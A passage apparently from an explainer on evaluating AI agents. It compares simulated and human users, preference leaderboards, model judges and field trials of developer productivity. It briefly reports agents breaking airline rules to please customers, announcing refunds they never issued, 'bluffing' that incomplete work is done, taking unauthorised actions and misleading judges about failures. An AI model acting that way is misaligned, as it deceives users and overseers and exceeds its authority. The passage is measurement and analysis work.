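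Trouble with instructions may also explain some of the failures with people. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the customer alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users.

These participants were following scripts, which real customers don't have. In one script, the customer's card has only $1,131 left for an order of more than $1,160, and the customer has a series of fallback requests to try in order. If a participant skips one, the final database may differ from the required one, and the agent then fails. An agent should cope with customers who are vague or mistaken, but some of the 14-point gap may reflect how closely the paid volunteers followed their instructions, and neither study shows how much.

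### When the customer and the score disagree

Participants judged 70.6% of the runs that failed the automatic check (a score of 0) to be successful. They judged 33% of the runs that passed (a score of 1) to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. If success was defined the same way for both figures, participants judged 67% of the passing runs successful, slightly less than the share for failing runs. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were also nearly the same for both groups of runs.

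Several different situations can produce this kind of conflict:

| What happened | Automatic score | Customer's likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a rule to grant the request | 0 | Success |
| The agent announced a refund but never issued it | 0 | Success, until no money arrives |
| The agent found a good solution that the task's author had missed | 0 | Success |
| The agent correctly refused and explained why | 1 | No, because of the policy |
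| The agent made the right change after many needless questions | 1 | Partial success or a low rating |

The fourth row is hardly a conflict, because the customer didn't get what they wanted and the agent was right to refuse. When participants chose the answer about a clearly explained policy, the automatic score was 1 in 81% of cases. The faulty airline tasks also produce false conflicts, so some customers who were satisfied despite a score of 0 may have been right.

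Other studies have found the same mismatch. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) had 36 people hold 239 conversations with two versions of an agent. By the automatic check, the versions succeeded in 29.5% and 36.4% of conversations, but participants thought the task was complete in 56.0% and 62.6%. The second version scored higher on both measures, but with about 120 conversations per version, a 7-point difference could be due to chance.

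In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) asked three people to read 150 customer-service conversations without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations these readers rated as satisfying. The failure rate in the whole sample was 57.3%, so choosing at random would have worked as well. A language model that could also see the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and was asked to consider company policy, did better. The agent had failed in 20.0% of the conversations the model accepted, compared with 40.2% of all those it graded. Although the model was also answering a different question, the result suggests that people miss failures largely because a conversation doesn't show them what changed in the database.

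A customer can judge whether the agent was clear, how much effort the conversation took and whether the outcome met their need. But they usually can't tell whether the refund went through, and they have no authority to waive the company's rules. If an agent changes a ticket that the airline's policy says it can't change, the passenger is pleased, but the airline loses money and treats other passengers with the same ticket unfairly. That run should count as a failure even if the passenger rates it highly.

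The automatic score shouldn't replace the customer's verdict either. A rule that makes most customers unhappy may be a bad rule, and the company won't find that out from a check that enforces it. An agent that makes the right change after exhausting the customer has also done a worse job than one that makes it quickly. So it makes sense to publish both results and read the conversations where they conflict. On Zhou and colleagues' figures, only about 43% of runs (67% of 63.6%) passed the automatic check and also satisfied the customer that the task was done. This figure understates the agents' success in one respect, because it leaves out correct refusals.

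Simulated users aren't a good substitute for the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and its scores for willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It was slightly stricter than people in judging task success.

### Which simulator, and which people

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two equally good agents could therefore get scores this far apart if they were tested with different simulated users.

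They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, most of them through Prolific, to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. Each person did four tasks. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user.

The agent succeeded in 50.0% of runs on these tasks with simulated users and 45.2% with American participants. These overall rates are close because errors at different levels of simulated success partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of participants on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated user, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. The average gap per level was 15.1 points.

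Some of that gap is an artefact of how they sorted the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time ($0.8^5 = 0.33$), and the task is then recorded as having a success rate of zero. In new runs with the same simulated user, the agent would probably pass some of these tasks. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the test with a less polite simulated user, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. They attribute this to the prompt, but chance would have moved some tasks anyway. Zhou and colleagues largely avoid the problem by averaging over many simulators.

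The differences between groups of American participants are harder to dismiss:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

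The difference between the two dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The estimate for the oldest group is less certain because that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were smaller and not significant.

It isn't clear what causes the dialect gap. The two groups wrote messages of similar length and were about equally polite. But the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of conversations, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English). All the speakers of the first dialect were Black and all the speakers of the second were white, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups.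 Whatever the cause, testing with one standard simulated user would hide the gap, because the agent's overall success rate with that user (50.0%) is almost exactly the same as its rate with speakers of Standard American English.

Telling the simulated user to be less polite reduced the average gap by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it a name and a home city from a particular country reduced the gap for Indian participants and increased it for Kenyan participants.

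### Can simulated users still rank agents?

If simulated users raised every agent's success rate by 14 points, they would still rank the agents correctly. Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. each tested only one agent with real people, so their studies can't show whether simulated users change the ranking. But the tests in *UserSWE* showed that changing the simulated user affects some agents more than others.

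*SimulatorArena* offers the most favourable evidence for simulated users. In its 909 conversations, 107 people got help with a maths problem or a document from one of nine models. Dou and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each user. Ratings from the simulated conversations were closer to the human ones when GPT-4o had a profile of the real person, with details such as message length, grammar and what the person already knew. The rank correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. The simulation cost less than 3% as much as testing with people.

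These correlations are based on 27 groups of conversations, so the 0.77 could plausibly be from about 0.55 to 0.9. The nine models also varied widely in ability, which makes them easier to rank. For documents, people rated all but two small Microsoft models about the same. The method also needs a real conversation from each person before it can imitate them, so it can extend a human study but not replace one.

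*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test, based on 351 sessions in which people had asked agents to build things they actually wanted, such as web apps and games. Six simulators replayed these sessions with nine agents, and the researchers compared each simulator's ranking of the agents with one based on real users' reactions. The best simulator, built with the *SimulatorArena* method, had a Kendall correlation of 0.67, which with no ties means it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. The simulator that behaved most like real users overall got only 26 pairs right.

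One of their examples shows how a simulated user can miss the difference between two agents. The user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files, and the other delivered only text prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

The same researchers introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of them, and the measures from *SimulatorArena* detected six. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, which is less impressive because they designed both the faults and the measures. Still, counting polite words won't reveal when a simulated user writes like a person but asks for the wrong thing.

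Simulated customers that sound more human can even make the results less accurate. Chopra and colleagues developed personas that readers took for human 80.4% of the time, about as often as they recognised real people and far more often than the standard simulated user (46.5%). Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, tested these personas against 483 of the human conversations that Zhou, Sun and colleagues had collected. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite as the customer, the agent's success rate differed from the human figure by 21 points without a persona and 34 points with one. Kantharuban and Mueller were promoting a rival method, which reduced the error to 12 points, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues found something similar with their own prompt, which asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The model became less polite, and so more like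 people, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as they did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### A smaller test with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues propose using simulated users for broad comparisons and then running a smaller set of tasks with real people. The set should cover every domain and include easy and hard tasks. Testers would report whether the ranking and main conclusions stayed the same.

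The study's human results, like simulated ones, should be read with caution. The participants were role-playing, so they lost nothing if a refund never arrived. All of them lived in the United States, 89% had English as their main language, and only three attempted each task. The researchers repeated part of the study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five simulators, and the ranking of the simulators barely changed. But no people talked to that agent, so we don't know how they would have behaved with it.

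The proposal is sensible, but a small human test can confirm only large differences. If two agents succeed about 64% of the time, each needs about 180 conversations with people for a 10-point gap between them to equal two standard errors. At *SimulatorArena*'s price, that would cost around $4,000 in total. For a 5-point gap, each agent needs about 740 conversations, at a total cost of around $16,000. Giving both agents the same tasks would reduce these numbers somewhat.

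Simulation is also least reliable when agents perform similarly. Bodhwani and colleagues compared 25 agent configurations, using simulated customers and a language model as the grader. The grader preferred the agent with the lower automatic success rate 31% of the time when the two agents' rates differed by less than 10 points, and less than 1% of the time otherwise. A company therefore has the most reason to test with people when choosing between similar agents, though it also needs the most conversations to tell them apart.

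## Preference votes and model judges

A test with a few hundred paid participants can rarely show which of two similar agents is better, but a public website can collect judgements from far more people. Arena, a company formerly called LMArena, runs such a site. For most of its leaderboards, users see two anonymous answers to their request and vote for the better one.

### From votes to a ranking

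Win rates alone don't give a fair ranking, because one model may have met weaker opponents than another. Arena's vote-based leaderboards therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each competitor $i$ a score $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

A program then finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

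Suppose agent A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 90 against C. A's odds against B are 3 to 1, so its score is higher than B's by $\ln 3$, or 1.10. B's odds against C are 2 to 1, so its score is higher than C's by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. A's score is therefore 1.79 higher than C's, and the model predicts that A would win 6 out of 7 votes against C, although no votes have compared them directly. The scale used in chess multiplies these differences by about 174, which puts A 191 points above B and 311 above C.

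The prediction can be wrong. If voters who compared A with C were evenly split, no set of three scores would fit all the results. This can easily happen when people value different things, for example if A's websites look better than B's but C's are more reliable than A's. The ranking then averages over this disagreement, which a reader might want to know about.

### What can distort a vote

Voters may favour an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. LMArena's public ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, can produce a leaderboard that controls for style. Style control usually involves adding differences in style to the Bradley–Terry equation and estimating how strongly they affect the votes. But an answer may be longer because it is more thorough, and the correction then removes credit it deserved. Style control also can't detect false claims that are stated confidently. In July 2026 Arena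 added a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as votes.

Developers can choose which results the public sees. In 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. In an LMArena example, OpenAI's o3 scores 1,079, with an interval from 1,073 to 1,086. If 27 equally good variants had errors of that size, the highest score would be about 7 points too high on average.

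The voters are also self-selected, and they bring their own tasks. In one week of 2026, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in its Agent Mode, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research. A ranking based on these tasks may not hold for work such as processing insurance claims.

People often see an agent's result without the steps that led to it. Participants in the τ-bench study approved of most runs that had failed the database check. *Computer Agent Arena* (2026) reduces this problem by letting people watch two anonymous agents operate computers. Voters can rate individual steps, and they judge both whether each agent did the task correctly and which agent they prefer. This takes voters longer, and some harmful changes may still not show on the screen.

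### Feedback on whole sessions

Some jobs run to hundreds of turns, and few people would do such a job twice to compare two agents. In Agent Mode, Arena therefore assigns each session to one randomly chosen model and doesn't reveal its name. The company infers the model's quality from four signals, which count equally:

- **Task completion:** how often the user's final click on a task is an approval.
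- **Praise vs complaint:** how often a user's messages contain more praise than complaint.
- **Steerability:** how often the agent's next response after a correction satisfies the user.
- **Bash reliability:** how few attempts the agent needs to get a command working after its own mistake.

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better a model does than the average model. If $\bar{y}_m$ is the average outcome of sessions with model $m$ and there are $K$ models, the estimate is essentially

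$$\bar{y}_m - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bar{y}_j$$

with more weight on recent sessions. Three models with success rates of 70%, 60% and 50% would get +10, 0 and −10 points. If a fourth model with a rate of 80% joined, the first three would drop to +5, −5 and −15 without any change in their behaviour.

Random assignment prevents one model from getting all the easy tasks or all the patient users, but it doesn't prevent bias in signals that depend on what happens later in the session. Suppose agents A and B make mistakes on the same ten hard tasks, and each fixes five of them when corrected. B also makes mistakes on 30 easy tasks and fixes all of those. B's steerability is then 35/40, or 88%, and A's is 50%, although A is clearly the better agent. Bash reliability has the same weakness.

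The task completion score depends on which users click. If users of one agent tend to leave in frustration without clicking, its failures aren't counted and its score rises. Arena also sometimes switches models when a session is about to break, which could hide the first model's failures.

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covers 1,064,228 sessions and 69 models. These are some of its results from 22 November:

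| Model | Index | Task completion score | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 | 1,277 | $5.53 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 is slightly ahead on task completion. Claude Fable 5.2's lead therefore comes from its scores for praise, corrections and command errors. If the index is a plain average of the four signal scores, Claude Fable 5.2 averages about 1,537 on those three signals and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 1,323. Claude Fable 5.2 costs four times as much, so someone who cares only about finished tasks has little reason to choose it based on these figures.

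Arena doesn't use the Bradley–Terry model for this index, so a lead of 107 points doesn't correspond to any particular win rate, even though the scores look like chess ratings.

User approval is also weak evidence when an agent presents incomplete work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". The company's Alignment Index counts such claims, along with unauthorised actions and statements that the agent wrongly attributes to the user. The first edition covered 90,000 sessions with 27 models. Grok 4.7 was among the highest scorers, but it had one of the worst cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker. The two organisations define misconduct differently, and Gray Swan builds its own scenarios while Arena observes real user requests. An agent may have a good record in ordinary sessions only because it had few chances to cheat.

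### Checking a model judge against people

Votes take time to collect, so testers often ask a language model for a verdict. This model judge receives the task, the agent's result and sometimes the trajectory. Its verdict may depend on which answer comes first, so careful testers present each pair in both orders. Judges also tend to favour their own responses, and Arena found that language models prefer them 70% more often than humans do. For example, if people chose a model's answer in 40% of comparisons, the model would choose it in 68%.

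The usual check is to compare the judge's verdicts with people's. The share of matching verdicts can be misleading, because two graders who each pass 90% of runs at random will agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the graders' verdicts were unrelated. If these two graders agree on 91% of runs, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

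### A judge that uses the application

Many model judges of software read only the code, whereas people also use the application. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge does better when an agent first tries the software. They used 6,858 pairs of web applications from Arena, including games and data tools. In each pair, two anonymous models had each built an application from the same request, and the user had chosen one. An agent spent up to 30 steps clicking, typing and scrolling in each application, and the judge then received a record of these steps and the code.

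As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash predicted the users' choices correctly 65.6% of the time from code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added and 69.1% with the record of use. The increase from 65.6% to 69.1% amounts to about 240 more correct predictions. None of the additions made a significant difference when GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge, so the benefit depends on how well the judge can use the added information.

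Agreement of 69.1% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.38, since guessing would be right half the time. But each label is one person's choice, and other people might have chosen differently. Suppose 80% of people prefer the better application in every pair. A judge that always picked the better application would then match only 80% of the votes, and two people would agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). Without a second vote on the same pairs, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining 31% comes from the judge's errors and how much from disagreement between people. Chi and colleagues also removed ties and nearly identical pairs, which probably made the choices easier to predict.

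They then asked a more factual question, whether a game met a given requirement, such as letting the player stand on platforms. A judge that read the code scored 77.0%, and one that also played the game scored 81.6%. Each score is the average of two success rates, one for recognising working requirements and one for detecting broken ones. The judges recognised working requirements about equally well (91.0% and 92.1%), but playing the game raised the detection of broken ones from 63.0% to 71.1%. Because 323 of the 412 requirements were broken, the judges were correct on a lower share of all requirements, about 69% and 76%.

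Chi and colleagues also let an agent repair the games, using its own verdicts as feedback. It fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements within five attempts when it could play the game and 55.4% when it could only read the code. A stronger model decided which repairs had worked, so these rates depend on that model's accuracy. The advantage of playing remained when the stronger model judged from code alone, so it is less likely that the agent merely learned to satisfy a similar judge.

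### Why agreement is higher for narrow questions

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs of agents operating phone apps. Two to four people labelled each run as a success or failure and settled disagreements by discussion. The best LLM judge tested matched the final labels in 90.9% of runs.

That is higher than the 88.4% agreement between pairs of annotators, but the judge may still be less accurate than a typical annotator. If two annotators make independent errors and agree 88.4% of the time, each is right about 94% of the time and would match the final label more often than the judge does.

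The best judge was one of the simplest. It received the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots, and with GPT-5-mini it used about 3,500 tokens per run. A more elaborate judge from an existing benchmark used 21,900 tokens and was no more accurate. Providing only the last screenshot lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, presumably because some evidence appears earlier in the run.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement with human labels. Its agents handle vague requests on a simulated phone, such as booking the user's "usual restaurant". For that request, the judge decides separately whether the agent made a reservation and whether the restaurant, time and party size are right. On 100 runs that people also labelled, the judge agreed with them on 95.7% of such criteria and 97.0% of whole tasks.

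| Study | Question for the judge | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | Which application did the user prefer? | 69.1% | about 0.38 |
| Wang and colleagues | Did the agent complete the task? | 90.9% | about 0.82 |
| Ning and colleagues | Did the agent meet this criterion? | 95.7% | 0.89 |

The first two kappas are estimates that assume chance agreement of 50%. Correcting for chance leaves the order unchanged, so the differences must have other causes.

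One cause is that a reservation for four people at 7:30 is either right or wrong, while the choice between two websites involves taste, and a voter may never notice the feature that another voter cares about most. The labels also differ in quality, because the phone labels were discussed and each website label is a single vote. The judge in iPrefBench also sees the criteria, the user's profile and the hidden details of the request, which together are close to an answer key. Those details would not be available for most real requests.

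High agreement on narrow criteria shows that a judge can apply them, but the criteria may still leave out things the user cares about, and a score averaged over them may not be meaningful. In iPrefBench, Claude Opus 5 met 91.6% of the criteria for completing actions, but it met every criterion in only 47.7% of tasks. It often took the right kind of action but got a detail wrong.

### Judges that look for evidence

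A judge sometimes needs facts that the trajectory doesn't contain. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the final state of each environment and let the judge inspect it with tools. The judge could open a file, query a database or look up a claimed release date. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories from web search, data systems and office software.

Shi and colleagues score judges by F1, which combines the share of accepted runs that really succeeded with the share of successful runs that the judge accepted:

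$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{true acceptances}}{2 \times \text{true acceptances} + \text{false acceptances} + \text{false rejections}}$$

Access to the environment raised the judges' average F1 by 0.13, to 0.72. This is a modest result and isn't comparable with 72% accuracy, because a judge that accepts every run gets an F1 of 0.67 if half the runs are successful. For cost reasons, the judges with tools ran on only two models, GPT-5-mini at low effort and DeepSeek-V3.2, and stronger models may well do better.

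In other cases someone has to create the evidence, because an observer can't tell how an agent handles a broken promise if nobody breaks one. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, placed the judge in a simulated household, where it played a member of the family and provoked the situations it had to assess. Its verdicts on 32 social criteria matched human labels 70% of the time, compared with 40% for a judge that searched the logs of ordinary sessions and 33% for one that only read them.

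Most of this gap comes from missing evidence. The judge that searched the logs gave a verdict in only 54% of cases, and its "insufficient" answers counted as mismatches. Roughly two thirds of its verdicts were right, about the same share as for the judge that took part. Staging situations therefore lets a judge assess more behaviour but doesn't make each verdict more accurate. It also changes what the tester measures, since an agent that copes badly with staged insults may rarely meet real ones.

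### When a judge's errors change the ranking

An imperfect judge can still rank agents correctly. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of successful runs and 15% of failed ones. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time gets a measured rate of 0.95 × 60% + 0.15 × 40% = 63%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time gets 55%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better agent still ranks higher.

The agents' ranking can change if the judge's error rates differ between them. If the weaker agent describes its failures persuasively and the judge accepts 35% of them as successes, its measured success rate rises to 65% and it moves into first place. So testers should check a judge's error rates separately for each agent, especially if one of the agents uses the same model as the judge.

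Wang and colleagues found that judges with higher overall accuracy tended to rank agents more faithfully. Precision, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded, was not associated with faithful rankings. A very strict judge can have high precision while rejecting many successful runs. In the hardest cases, they found one judge model mostly too strict and another mostly too lenient, so changing the judge can shift every success rate on a leaderboard.

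### Do preferences express reward or regret?

Developers also use preferences to train models. The usual method treats the scores in the Bradley–Terry equation as rewards, which implies that people tend to prefer the run that has collected more reward. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people instead judge unfinished work by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what else the agent could have done.

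In an invented example, two agents look for a flight for the same customer, and the reward is the money saved on the final booking. The first agent has reserved the best seat, which would save £100, while the second has let that seat go and can now save at most £40. Neither has booked yet, so both have a reward of zero and the usual method predicts an even split of votes. But if each agent then books the best seat still available to it, the first agent's regret is £0 and the second's is £60. With £40 as one unit of score, the Bradley–Terry equation predicts from these regrets that 82% of people prefer the first run.

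Kim and colleagues define the regret of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ as

$$V^{*}(s) - Q^{\mu}(s, a)$$

$V^{*}(s)$ is the expected return of the best policy from state $s$ onward. $Q^{\mu}(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ and then continues with $\mu$, the policy that produced the run. Both also include a penalty for departing from a reference model. The regret of a run is the sum of the regrets of its steps. The best policy is a much more demanding comparator than the best fixed action, which is used for external regret. The definition also makes a promising step count for less if the agent usually follows it with a bad one. Kim and colleagues point out that evaluators may reverse their preference if they expect a bad continuation.

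Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO) replaces reward with negative regret and trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected runs. In experiments presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, it consistently improved results on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and human preference datasets.

These gains are evidence that the training rule is useful. They don't establish that people think in terms of regret, because the rule also accounts for which policy produced each run, and that could help whatever criterion the voters used. Results on mathematics problems also don't show how the method would work for an agent whose customers and tools react to it.

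Votes on finished runs can't easily settle the question, because return and regret rank two agents the same way when both complete the same task from the same starting point. A better test would show people unfinished runs with equal rewards and vary only the option the agent passed up and whether people know about it. Their knowledge matters because a customer who never hears of the £100 saving may be quite happy with £40.

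## Field trials and records of deployed agents

People can be pleased with an agent's help and still misjudge how much it helped them. Researchers can reveal this with a randomised trial, in which they collect real tasks, randomly choose which ones people may use AI for, and compare completion times.

### Developers with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 software developers. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code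 editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could choose not to use AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

The effect of AI on completion time is

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

Jobs took 19% longer with AI, so a job that took an hour without it took about 71 minutes with it. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, which would be 48 minutes for the same job. Experts had predicted even larger savings, of 39% among those in economics and 38% among those in machine learning.

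The developers underestimated how long they took with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80). If people still underestimate by that much, someone who reports halving their time has saved only about a quarter of it. Nobody has shown that the same factor applies to current agents, but it is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much faster they work. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked instead how much more value they create with AI. Using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand saves a lot of time, but adds little value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project. Asking about value is better, though people still answer from their own impressions.

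Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin toss, AI couldn't improve the result by producing longer code or splitting a job into several smaller ones. The main weakness is the small, unusual sample. The developers knew their code extremely well, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, several of them specific to this setting. They don't conclude that AI slows down developers in general. The trial also measured developer and tool together, so it can't separate the effect of a poor suggestion from the effect of a developer's decision to spend half an hour on it.

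### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reports these estimates alongside the original one:

| Trial | Developers | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
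| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any issue that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

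Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and the other two take two hours with AI and twenty without. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight to the trial, it shows no effect.

Unfinished work can bias the estimate in the same direction. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI, and if people mostly abandon long tasks, the recorded times understate how long work takes in that condition. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took. METR thinks AI probably did speed up these developers by early 2026 and that its estimate is a lower bound, but the trial can't show how much larger the true effect is.

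METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, reports a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone did the same task with AI, this design avoids the problem of withheld tasks. However, the result shows only how much better one model is than the other for this task, not how much either helps compared with working without AI.

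Company records provide a larger sample but lack random assignment. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. It compares the change at a firm after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without adoption, which is wrong if, for example, firms tend to buy agents just before a period of growth.

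In the firms studied, assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the firms' output didn't rise in proportion. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. METR's first trial counted the time developers spent revising their code after a review, but not the reviewer's time, so it would miss part of this extra work.

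### Completion rates inside OpenAI

A company can also record how often its agents finish the work that its staff give them. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does this for the company's own researchers. It estimates how often agents completed a task without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

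The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25% when they wrote code for running and serving models.

According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company judged success with an AI classifier that examined each session, estimated how long the task would have taken a person, and looked for evidence of the outcome. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. It also recorded whether a person had intervened, as happened in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that OpenAI updated its methodology for the comparison between March and October, so rates from the two editions shouldn't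 be combined into one trend.

Excluding uncertain cases can greatly change the published success rate. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are uncertain, the published rate is 30/65, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. The uncertain cases probably also differ from the others, because a crashed program is easier to classify than a subtly wrong analysis.

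The mix of delegated tasks also changes over time, because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose they delegate only monitoring tasks, where agents always succeed 79% of the time, and serving tasks, where agents always succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 10% to 39% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain some of the increase it reports. It could remove this effect by testing each new model on the same sample of old tasks.

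A completion rate doesn't include the cost of the attempts either. The median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing per day at list prices in October. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. This is strong evidence that researchers value the agents, but they may misjudge how much the agents help, as the developers in METR's first trial did when they believed that AI was helping them.

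Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It also measures something different from OpenAI's 46%, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which company's agents are better.

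Both companies are evaluating their own products, and outside checks have been limited. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access but then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR measured progress on benchmarks at 1.9 times its historical rate and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Readers cannot check much of the basis for that judgement. METR also had no comparison case in which Anthropic did the same research without AI.

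The research group Epoch AI doesn't sell models, so it has less reason to judge them generously. It tried six models on tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's figures, since an agent can complete many separate tasks and still be a poor employee.

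### How much freedom users give agents

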